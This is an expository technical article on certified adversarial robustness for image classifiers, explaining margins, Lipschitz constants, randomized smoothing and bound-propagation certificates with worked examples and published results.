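# Certified robustness from margins and stable features: closed-form bounds and numerically computed certificates

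## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a particular classifier will assign the same label to a particular input after any change smaller than a stated size. For example, a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign might guarantee that the label stays "stop sign" however an attacker adjusts the pixels, as long as the total adjustment is under the limit.

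The need for such proofs comes from adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced the term, reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could switch a network's prediction, and that the same altered image often fooled networks with different layers or training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one picture "panda" but can give another label to a second picture that looks identical. Such changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, so ordinary testing does not reveal them. Testing against known attacks is better, but it shows only that those attacks failed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests, which led researchers to seek proofs.

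A certificate covers the stability of a prediction, not its correctness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### The size of a change

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. The changes to those numbers form a second list, δ. Most of the literature measures δ in one of two ways. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

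A certified radius means little until one knows its norm, because the two norms allow quite different attacks. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an l2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, shift 100 pixels by 25 grey levels out of 255, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel but lets the attacker change every pixel at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the image network GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an l-infinity change of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

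### Encoder, head and margin

Many classifiers have two parts. The *encoder* turns the input image into a feature vector, a shorter list of numbers that summarises the image, and the *head* turns that vector into one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The *margin* is the highest score minus the second-highest.

A large margin does not by itself make a network robust, because the scores of one network can change far faster than those of another. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around a photograph from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. For a standard network, ResNet-56, the margin started at 10.2 and fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A second network, built so that its scores could change only slowly, had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, even though its margin, by the paper's formula, was only about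 0.34.

So a second quantity has to accompany the margin. *Feature stability* is a limit on how far the feature vector can move when the input changes by a given amount. One way to express such a limit is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The constant is global if it covers all inputs and local if it covers only a neighbourhood. Another route is *randomized smoothing*, which replaces a model's output by its average or majority vote over copies of the input with added random noise. (Smoothing certifies the averaged model, and the original model gets no guarantee from it.)

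A *feature-space radius* is the distance the encoder's output features can move before the head's prediction changes. Attackers usually change inputs, so this radius is useful to a defender only when feature stability limits how far a change in the input can move the features.

### The true radius and its two bounds

The *true radius* of an input is the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. In symbols, with f for the classifier,

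r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) },

where "inf" picks out the smallest value that the distances reach or approach. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this definition. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compare with the correct label instead, which gives a misclassified input a radius of zero. The distinction is easy to miss when comparing averages across papers.

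For a neural network, r(x) is usually impractical to compute. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, networks whose only nonlinear operation sets negative numbers to zero. So no known method is fast on every case. The exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.

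We can bound the true radius from below and above. A *certified radius* is a proved lower bound, so no change smaller than this alters the label. A successful attack gives an upper bound because it finds an altered input with a different label, and the nearest such input can be no farther away than that one.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which starts at or near the input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. If a step lands outside the permitted ball around the input, the algorithm moves back to the nearest point in the ball.

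Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final error values clustered closely. This is decent evidence that the search does not miss much, but they acknowledge that it is not proof, because an isolated worse point could still exist that the search would not reach by following gradients.

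The two bounds can be far apart. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best lower bounds that one large family of methods can give. These methods replace each nonlinear step of the network with a looser constraint that is easier to optimise over. The radius from projected gradient descent was still consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports an average ratio of 3.4 for models that predict numbers instead of classes.

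Most of that gap probably arises because certificates underestimate the true radius. On small networks where the exact radius could be computed, Marro and Lombardi pooled seven attacks and found that the best result overestimated it by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compared its certified radii with exact ones from Reluplex, also on small networks, and found them two to three times smaller, though more than 10,000 times faster to compute. It is harder to know whether attacks stay this accurate on large networks, because there is no exact radius to compare them with.

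Comparing the two bounds can also reveal errors. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the certificate is false. In the regression study, optimisation found a smaller radius than the certified one for 2 of 100 samples. In each case one of the two numbers must be wrong, and the certificate alone would not have shown this.

### Sound, complete and tight

A certificate is *sound* if it never exceeds the true radius. An unsound certificate has no value as a proof, and some published formulas produce them. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a formula that gives a certified radius of 0.0299 for keeping a model's loss, its numerical measure of error, within 0.0001 of its starting value. A perturbation of size 0.01, which is within that radius, raises the loss by 0.00232, about 23 times the permitted amount.

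A sound radius is *complete* if no larger radius is also sound, which makes it equal to the true radius. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) defines the word this way. Elsewhere, "complete" describes a program that takes a proposed radius and always either proves it sound or produces a counterexample. The two usages are related because binary search with such a program converges to the true radius.

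A sound certificate is *tight* when it equals the largest radius provable from the information it uses, and loose when it falls well short of that. Suppose a method uses only how often a classifier gives each label under random noise. Many classifiers share those frequencies, and a sound certificate has to hold for the most fragile of them. Cohen and colleagues proved that their smoothing certificate is tight in this sense, because for any change beyond the certified radius, some classifier with the same frequencies would switch its label. The classifier in use may be much more robust, so a tight certificate can be far below its true radius, and only more information about the classifier can raise it.

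### A linear classifier, exactly

For a linear classifier, the two bounds are equal. With two classes, the classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the label. If the score is the difference between two class scores, its absolute value is the margin.

A change δ moves the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that movement is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. No change shorter than

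r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

can bring the score to zero, so the radius is sound. A change of exactly this length, pointed straight at the boundary, does bring the score to zero, so no larger radius would hold.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12 and the weight norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the true radius is 12/5 = 2.4. The nearest boundary point is (1.56, 0.08), and its score is 4.68 + 0.32 − 5 = 0. For l-infinity changes, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the radius drops to about 1.71.

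The l2 and l-infinity radii can differ far more in high dimensions than in two. With 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 in absolute value, and a margin of 2, the l2 weight norm is 1, so the l2 radius is 2. The absolute weights add up to 100, so the l-infinity radius is 0.02, or about five grey levels per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. Many tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction add up to a large change.

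With more than two classes, one computes a radius for each rival and keeps the smallest. The rival with the closest score may not have the nearest boundary. If rival A trails the winner by 2 and the difference between their weights has norm 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If rival B trails by 3 but its weight difference has norm 10, its boundary is only 0.3 away.

A deep network has no single weight vector, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Many heads are linear, however. For those the same division gives the feature-space radius exactly, and the difficulty moves to the encoder. (On a real computer rounding errors can spoil even the linear case, as Jin and colleagues demonstrated.)

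### From one input to a test set

A linear classifier with tiny margins has exact certificates but poor robustness. To judge a whole classifier, researchers report *certified accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under any attack of that size.

Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. In Cohen and colleagues' early results on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The same classifiers scored 67%, 57% and 44% respectively on unaltered images, because the training that made larger radii possible also reduced ordinary accuracy. A single certified accuracy figure omits both trade-offs.

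### Two senses of "stricter"

Authors call one certificate stricter than another for two unrelated reasons. The first is that its bound is closer to the true radius. If the true radius is 2.4, a certificate of 2.0 is stricter than one of 0.8, though both guarantee an unchanged label.

The term sometimes refers to a stronger guarantee. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies that the feature vector of an altered image keeps a minimum cosine similarity to that of the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. One of the paper's certified radii guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5, which means an angle of at most 60 degrees. The guarantee doesn't involve labels, which makes it attractive when one encoder serves several heads.

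A guarantee on features does not imply a guarantee on labels, or the reverse. Suppose a certificate limits feature movement to a distance of 1, and a linear two-class head has a margin of 3 and a weight norm of 5. The feature-space radius is the margin divided by the weight norm, or 0.6, so features can move within the certified limit and still cross the decision boundary. Conversely, if the head ignores one coordinate of the feature vector, an attacker can exceed a limit on feature movement by moving that coordinate as far as the encoder allows, without changing the label.

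Some certified radii come from a *closed-form bound*, a formula that can be evaluated directly (some papers call it the practical bound). Others are *numerically computed certificates*, which require root-finding, optimisation, integration or search. The extra computation can give a larger radius when the formula was loosened to keep it simple. If the formula is already tight, computation can improve the radius only by using more information about the classifier.

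The other question is whether guarantees on features help in practice. An encoder may be part of a system that captions images or answers questions about them. Such a system has no list of classes, and the attacker wants a particular output. Whether a certified limit on feature movement protects the system depends on how the certified radius compares with the size of the changes attackers make, and on how much feature movement the rest of the system can tolerate.

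## How do a margin and a limit on feature movement give a certified radius?

The calculation first finds how far the feature vector can move before the head's prediction changes, then converts that distance into a distance in the input.

Let z be the feature vector for an input x, and suppose a linear head scores class i as wᵢ·z + bᵢ. The predicted class c leads a rival j by a margin mⱼ. This margin is linear in z with weights w_c − wⱼ, so by the exact formula for a linear classifier, the boundary between c and j lies at distance mⱼ / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖₂ from z in feature space. The smallest such distance over all rivals is the feature-space radius.

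If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, an input change δ moves the feature vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. The label cannot change while that movement stays below the feature-space radius. The certified radius in the input is therefore

r = minⱼ mⱼ / (L ‖w_c − wⱼ‖₂).

With a single rival class, a margin of 1.2, a weight difference of norm 2 and an encoder with Lipschitz constant 3, the feature-space radius is 1.2/2 = 0.6 and the input radius is 0.6/3 = 0.2. An input change of 0.15, which is within that radius, moves the features by at most 0.45 and lowers the margin by at most 0.9, so the predicted class stays ahead by at least 0.3.

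### The first statements

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. They bounded how steep the difference between two class scores could become within a ball of radius R around the input, without separating encoder from head. They call this bound the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The margin divided by this constant is a certified radius, capped at R because the bound applies only inside the ball. The final certificate uses the R that gives the largest certified radius.

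It helps to bound the difference between the scores rather than each score separately, because scores often rise and fall together. If an input change raises both scores by 5, the margin stays the same, but a bound that adds the two movements would allow for a margin change of 10.

For linear classifiers, this certificate equals the true radius. For other classifiers, the certificate requires deriving an upper bound on the steepness. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds for kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. They warn that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

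Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, certified much larger networks by settling for a global Lipschitz constant, which they bounded by multiplying the constants of the layers. One of their two certificates is the formula above. The other treats the encoder and head as a single function with Lipschitz constant L_F and gives a radius of m / (√2 L_F), where m is the margin over the highest-scoring other class.

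The factor of root two arises because L_F limits the length of the change in the whole list of scores. A change of length 1 can lower the winner's score by 1, which cuts the margin by 1. It can also lower the winner's score by 0.707 and raise the rival's by 0.707, which cuts the margin by 1.414. For other norms, Massena and colleagues give a factor of 1 when both the input and the scores use l1, and 2 when both use l-infinity. The root-two factor also connects the two figures for the slowly changing network that Brau and colleagues plotted, since 0.34/√2 is about 0.24.

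For a linear head, the first certificate is at least as good as the second if L_F is the product of the encoder's and head's Lipschitz constants. If the two weight vectors in the worked example are (2, 0) and (0, 0), the head's constant is 2 and L_F is 6. The second certificate is then 1.2/(√2 × 6), or about 0.14, while the first is 0.2. With weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the two certificates are equal.

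Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained networks to have larger certified radii. During training, they added √2·c·L_F to the score of every incorrect class, where c is the desired radius, so an answer counted as right only if the correct class outscored every other class by more than that amount. In a small convolutional network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The median distance at which an attack fooled the ordinary network was 0.97, so half the images were now certified against changes of about that size.

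The gains were much smaller in a 16-layer network for reading house numbers. Its median certified radius was just above 0.029, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%.

### Where the slack enters

In the ordinary small network, the certificate of 0.012 was about 80 times smaller than the typical successful attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much of that gap came from each approximation.

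Most of the looseness came from multiplying the constants of successive layers. The product is a valid bound, but it is accurate only if successive layers stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has Lipschitz constant 3, so the product is 9. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.3, so the actual constant is 0.3 and the certificate is 30 times smaller than it needs to be. In the ordinary network, multiplying the constants loosened the bound by a factor of about 40.

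Using a global constant at a single input further reduces the certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would have nearly constant scores across large regions and sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions would determine its global constant, even for inputs far from them. For example, suppose the margin is 0.8 and its slope is at most 1 within a distance of 1 from the input, but reaches 10 elsewhere. The local constant certifies a radius of 0.8, while the global constant certifies only 0.08.

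Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global bound, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues put the loss at a factor of only 1.13. The figures are compatible because the global bound in the earlier paper was a product over layers and so included the first kind of slack.

Even with an exact local Lipschitz constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the true one, because the bound is calculated as if the input change that moves the features farthest also moves them straight towards the boundary. In the worked example, suppose the encoder multiplies the first input coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. If the weight difference is (2, 0), an attacker can reduce the margin by changing the first coordinate, and the true radius is 0.2, exactly as certified. If the weight difference is (0, 2), only the second coordinate affects the margin, which falls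 by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 per unit of input change. The true radius is then 1.2, six times the certified one.

Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their own bounds are pessimistic in the same way, because they allow for some output changes that no permitted input change can produce. In the ordinary network, the local certificate and the attack differed by a factor of 1.82, which combines the effect of this pessimism with any other causes of the gap.

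The three factors multiply to about 82, which matches the observed gap. The split between them is less certain because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true global and local constants by searching for steep gradients, which can miss the steepest one. If the true global constant was higher than their estimate, multiplication accounts for less than a factor of 40 and the later steps account for more of the gap.

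In the network with margin training, the same factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The certificate formula had not changed, so most of the original looseness was a property of the ordinary network's weights. (Computing a local constant numerically is another way to recover part of the loss.)

### Networks built with Lipschitz constant 1

A designer can also fix the constant in advance. If every layer of the encoder has Lipschitz constant at most 1, so does the whole encoder, and L disappears from the formula. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate then needs only one forward pass.

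The certified radii of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 depend on whether it can achieve large margins under that restriction and whether the layer-by-layer bound stays close to the true constant. A constant of 1 does not enlarge the radii by itself. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant also gives a network with constant 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the radii stay the same.

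An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Because it stretches no direction more than another, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of such layers doesn't loosen the bound. The nonlinear steps should preserve length too. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 design, does this by taking the absolute value of some coordinates and leaving the others unchanged.

Matrices are hard to keep orthogonal during training because an ordinary training step adds a small correction, and the result is usually no longer orthogonal. Many earlier methods store an unrestricted matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one at every step. For example, the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), produces an orthogonal matrix whenever A is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. These conversions take a lot of computation.

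*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, the matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A. Because training steps in large networks are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series, such as I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough. The remaining errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

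Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. *LipNeXt* therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

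The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues reported in January 2026. The strongest 2025 network in their comparison was BRONet, by Lai and colleagues. The radii are l2 distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and the other figures are percentages of test images.

| Network | Parameters | Extra synthetic training images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
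|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

These radii are small. Within a distance of 36/255, at most 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can change by one grey level each.

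On ImageNet, a *LipNeXt* network with 2 billion parameters had 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. The 3-point improvement that Hu and colleagues describe is over earlier networks trained without synthetic images. BRONet had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy when trained with synthetic images.

At a radius of 1, a separately trained *LipNeXt* had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network. *LipNeXt*'s accuracy on unaltered images was only 41.0%. Randomized smoothing had reached 37% certified accuracy at that radius in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results, so Lipschitz networks remain well behind it for larger changes.

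Their guarantee is also deterministic, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples. They are much faster too. Massena and colleagues found them about 600 times faster for networks that label every pixel of an image, with comparable certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names both approaches as the current leaders for l2 changes.

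### What small constants cost

The size of these networks may be related to their robustness. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how robust a classifier of a given size can be if it fits its training data very closely. One of their measures of robustness is the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score. For a two-class network with a single score, this is exactly the average certified radius.

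In high dimensions, the limit on that average is proportional to √(p/(nd)), apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples and d the input dimension. With one parameter per training example, this is 1/√d, or about 1/55 for CIFAR-10. To keep the limit from shrinking as the dimension grows, p must be on the order of nd, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

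This number is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and the relevant d may be the smaller number of dimensions along which natural images vary. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. It further assumes that the task contains some error that no classifier in the family can avoid, and that the network fits its training data better than this error would allow on new data. Even then, the theorem shows that many parameters are necessary but doesn't show that they are enough.

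von Berg and colleagues tested the prediction on fully connected networks that reached at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to a successful attack and the average margin divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant both increased with width and then levelled off. These networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so they are weak evidence about good image classifiers.

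The *LipNeXt* experiments are more relevant, and their results partly agree. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, the larger network did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii (see the table). Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding synthetic images raised both kinds of accuracy.

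### Closed forms that exploit structure

The general formula is so loose partly because it describes the encoder with a single number, L. If the encoder or head has a simpler structure, a formula can use more information without needing a search.

The simplest case is a linear encoder, z = Wx. With a linear head, the whole classifier is linear, so the exact formula applies directly to the input. For head weights u, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives the input-space radius as m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for l2 changes and m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for l-infinity changes. With several classes, u becomes the difference between two weight vectors.

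In the example with stretches of 3 and 0.5 and a weight difference of (0, 2), Wᵀu is (0, 1). The formula therefore gives the true radius of 1.2, whereas the general one gave 0.2. It avoids underestimating the radius because it combines the encoder and head before taking a norm.

Steunou and colleagues use these formulas to argue for sparse projections, in which each feature depends on only a few pixels. The argument is stronger for l-infinity than for l2. A feature that spreads its weight over many pixels has a much larger l1 norm than l2 norm, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, but the two norms are equal if the feature uses a single pixel. Sparsity can therefore make an l-infinity attack much less effective.

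For l2, their proof relies on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In ordinary, dense principal component analysis, that factor is exactly 1. In their sparse version, each row of W has length 1 but the rows need not be orthogonal, so the factor is at least 1. A sparse projection could still have a larger l2 radius for a particular head and image, but the bound does not prove that it does. Their experiments also used a small nonlinear head, for which the exact formulas do not hold and only a product of Lipschitz constants is available.

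Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, allow a nonlinear head but require it to be convex, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. Their classifier computes a score g(φ(x)), where φ is a simple encoder and g is the convex head, and predicts class 1 when the score is positive. Since g lies above its tangent plane at φ(x), it can't reach zero any sooner than the plane does. The radius in the input is

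r = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) ‖∇g(φ(x))‖),

where ∇g is the gradient of the head and Lip(φ) is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. For l2 changes both use the l2 norm. For l-infinity changes the gradient takes the l1 norm, as the weights did for a linear classifier. Without Lip(φ), the formula gives the feature-space radius.

The bound uses the head's gradient at one point, so it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the head. The encoder in the experiments was φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is an average over the dataset. This encoder's l2 Lipschitz constant is at most √2, so the radius shrinks only slightly when converted from feature space to input space.

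The guarantee covers only class 1. Take g(z) = z² − 1. At z = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the formula certifies a distance of 1.33, which is below the true distance of 2. At z = 0 the score is −1, which means class 2, and the slope is 0. The tangent line never reaches zero, although the boundary is only 1 away. A convex function can rise much faster than its tangent, so the tangent cannot certify a radius when the score is negative.

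In some applications, protecting one class is enough. Spammers want their messages classified as legitimate, but nobody tries to get legitimate mail classified as spam. A defender can enlarge the radii for class 1 by lowering the threshold for predicting it, but this produces more false alarms, so Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods at the threshold where both classes had equal accuracy. They report radii competitive with the leading methods on two-class tasks such as malware detection and telling cats from dogs.

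The third structure is in the distribution of the features. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's feature vectors, with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. Their classifier, ELLIPS, gives class i the score

−(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of examples in that class. The first term penalises distance from the class mean, and it does so more heavily in directions where the class varies little. Statisticians know this classifier as quadratic discriminant analysis.

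The difference between two such scores is a quadratic function of z, so one can bound it with its slope and curvature. If the features move by a distance t, the margin remains at least m − 2ct + λt². Here 2c is the steepest slope of the margin at z over all rivals, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of any of the matrices Σⱼ⁻¹ − Σ_c⁻¹, where Σ_c belongs to the predicted class. A negative λ means that the margin may fall faster as the features move farther. Solving for the distance at which the bound reaches zero gives

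r = m / (c + √(c² + max(−λ, 0)·m)).

This is a feature-space radius. With m = 1.2, c = 1 and λ = 0, it is 0.6, the same as for the linear head in the first example. With λ = −1, it falls to about 0.48. If all classes have the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and the formula becomes the margin divided by the norm of a weight difference. When λ is positive, the formula leaves out curvature that would help the defender, so it is looser than necessary.

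The radius follows from the algebra of the scores, whatever data produced the means and covariances, so the features need not be Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption is used in a separate result about certified accuracy. If the real feature distribution differs from the fitted mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε, certified accuracy falls at most √(ε/2) below its value under the mixture. For example, a divergence of 0.02 would allow a drop of up to 10 percentage points.

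The radius in the input is the feature-space radius divided by a Lipschitz constant of the encoder, but the paper applies this constant incorrectly. Its main theorem multiplies only the square root in the denominator by the constant, while the derivation requires multiplying the whole denominator. With m = 1.2, c = 1, λ = 0 and a constant of 3, the published formula gives 1.2/(3 + 1) = 0.3, but the correct radius is 0.2. An input change of 0.3 could move the features by 0.9, which exceeds the feature-space radius of 0.6. The version in the appendix multiplies the whole denominator but includes an extra factor of λ that the derivation does not justify.

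A further weakness of the experiments is that the input radii are estimated, not proven. Emmanouilidis and colleagues used a pretrained image encoder and estimated its local Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, a sampling method that does not bound the constant. With these radii, the paper reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.5% at a radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0, and on ImageNet of 45.7% at 1.0. These figures should not be ranked with the Lipschitz networks' results.

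The method was also not especially fast, despite its closed-form radius. It took 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 3.0 minutes for randomized smoothing in the same test.

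## How much larger is the radius when it is computed numerically?

Numerical certificates can prove larger radii than a single Lipschitz constant can because they use more detail about the network's behaviour near a particular input, but they require more computation. In one set of tests on small networks, an exact local Lipschitz constant would have given radii 3 to 11 times as large as those from the product of the layer norms.

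### One network, six certificates

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and the margin

m(x) = 2 − relu(x) − 3 relu(−x),

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the margin is 1. As x increases, the margin falls steadily and reaches zero at x = 2. As x decreases, the margin first rises to 2 at x = 0, then falls three times as fast and reaches zero at x = −2/3. The nearest boundary is at x = 2, so the true radius is 1.

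The certificate that takes the least computation uses the product of the layers' norms. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second has weights −1 and −3, with norm √10. The product is √20, about 4.47, and dividing the margin by it gives a certified radius of 0.22.

The true global Lipschitz constant is 3, the steepest slope anywhere, and it certifies a radius of 0.33. The product is larger because it allows for a change that moves both hidden units at once, even though x and −x are never both positive. For real ReLU networks, the exact global constant is NP-hard to compute, so this step already takes a lot of computation.

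The slope is at most 1 in absolute value within a distance of 1 from x = 1, so the local constant certifies a radius of 1.0, which is the true radius. Local constants can be smaller than global ones even for a single ReLU, whose global constant is 1. If its input rises from −1 to 1, its output changes by 1 over a distance of 2, a ratio of only 0.5. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) derives this ratio for any starting point and uses it to bound whole layers.

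More accurate local bounds need optimisation. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, and add a test that can confirm a bound is exact. The calculation becomes intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network with the same outputs near the chosen input.

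*Interval bound propagation* starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, and finally for the margin, without using slopes. If that whole range is positive, the label cannot change. For a ball of radius ε up to 1 around x = 1, the first hidden unit lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the second stays at 0. The margin is therefore at least 1 − ε, which again certifies a radius of 1.0. The method takes about as much computation as running a somewhat larger network once.

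The interval bound can be loose because it treats the units as independent. If the starting point moves to x = 0.25, the margin is 1.75 and the nearest boundary is at −2/3, so the true radius is 0.917. In a ball of radius 0.7, x runs from −0.45 to 0.95. The first unit can reach 0.95 and the second 0.45, so the interval bound on the margin is 2 − 0.95 − 1.35 = −0.3, and the test fails. The actual lowest margin in the ball is 0.65, because x cannot be at both ends of its range at once.

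*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of this dependence. Instead of a range, it gives each unit two straight-line bounds, one above its output and one below, written in terms of earlier units and eventually of the input. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of its graph:

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. Zhao explains that such a relaxation must include every output the network can produce, and may include others that it can't. In the example, the upper lines turn the bound on the margin into a straight line in x, which is lowest at one end of the ball. At radius 0.7 its values at the two ends are 0.65 and 1.05, so the bound is exact.

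CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the relaxation by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

| Certificate | Radius at x = 1 | Radius at x = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Interval bound propagation | 1.00 | 0.63 |
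| Linear bound propagation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Exact search | 1.00 | 0.92 |

At x = 0.25, the local constant is no better than the global one, because any ball large enough to be useful contains the steep part of the graph.

### What exact search adds

Linear bounds are exact in that network only because both hidden units lower the margin. A second network mixes the signs:

m(x) = 0.6 − relu(x) + 2 relu(x − 0.5).

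Its margin is never below 0.1, so an input at x = 0 has an unlimited true radius. But over the ball from −1 to 1, the upper line for the first unit is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0.5 this line is at 0.75, while the unit's output is 0.5. The best linear lower bound on the margin is then −0.15, so the certificate fails.

*Branch and bound* splits the problem at the point where a unit switches on or off. If x is at least 0, the first unit equals x exactly, and choosing a slope of 0.5 for the second unit's lower line gives a margin of at least 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. If x is negative, both units are off and the margin is 0.6. The margin is positive in both cases, so the whole ball is safe.

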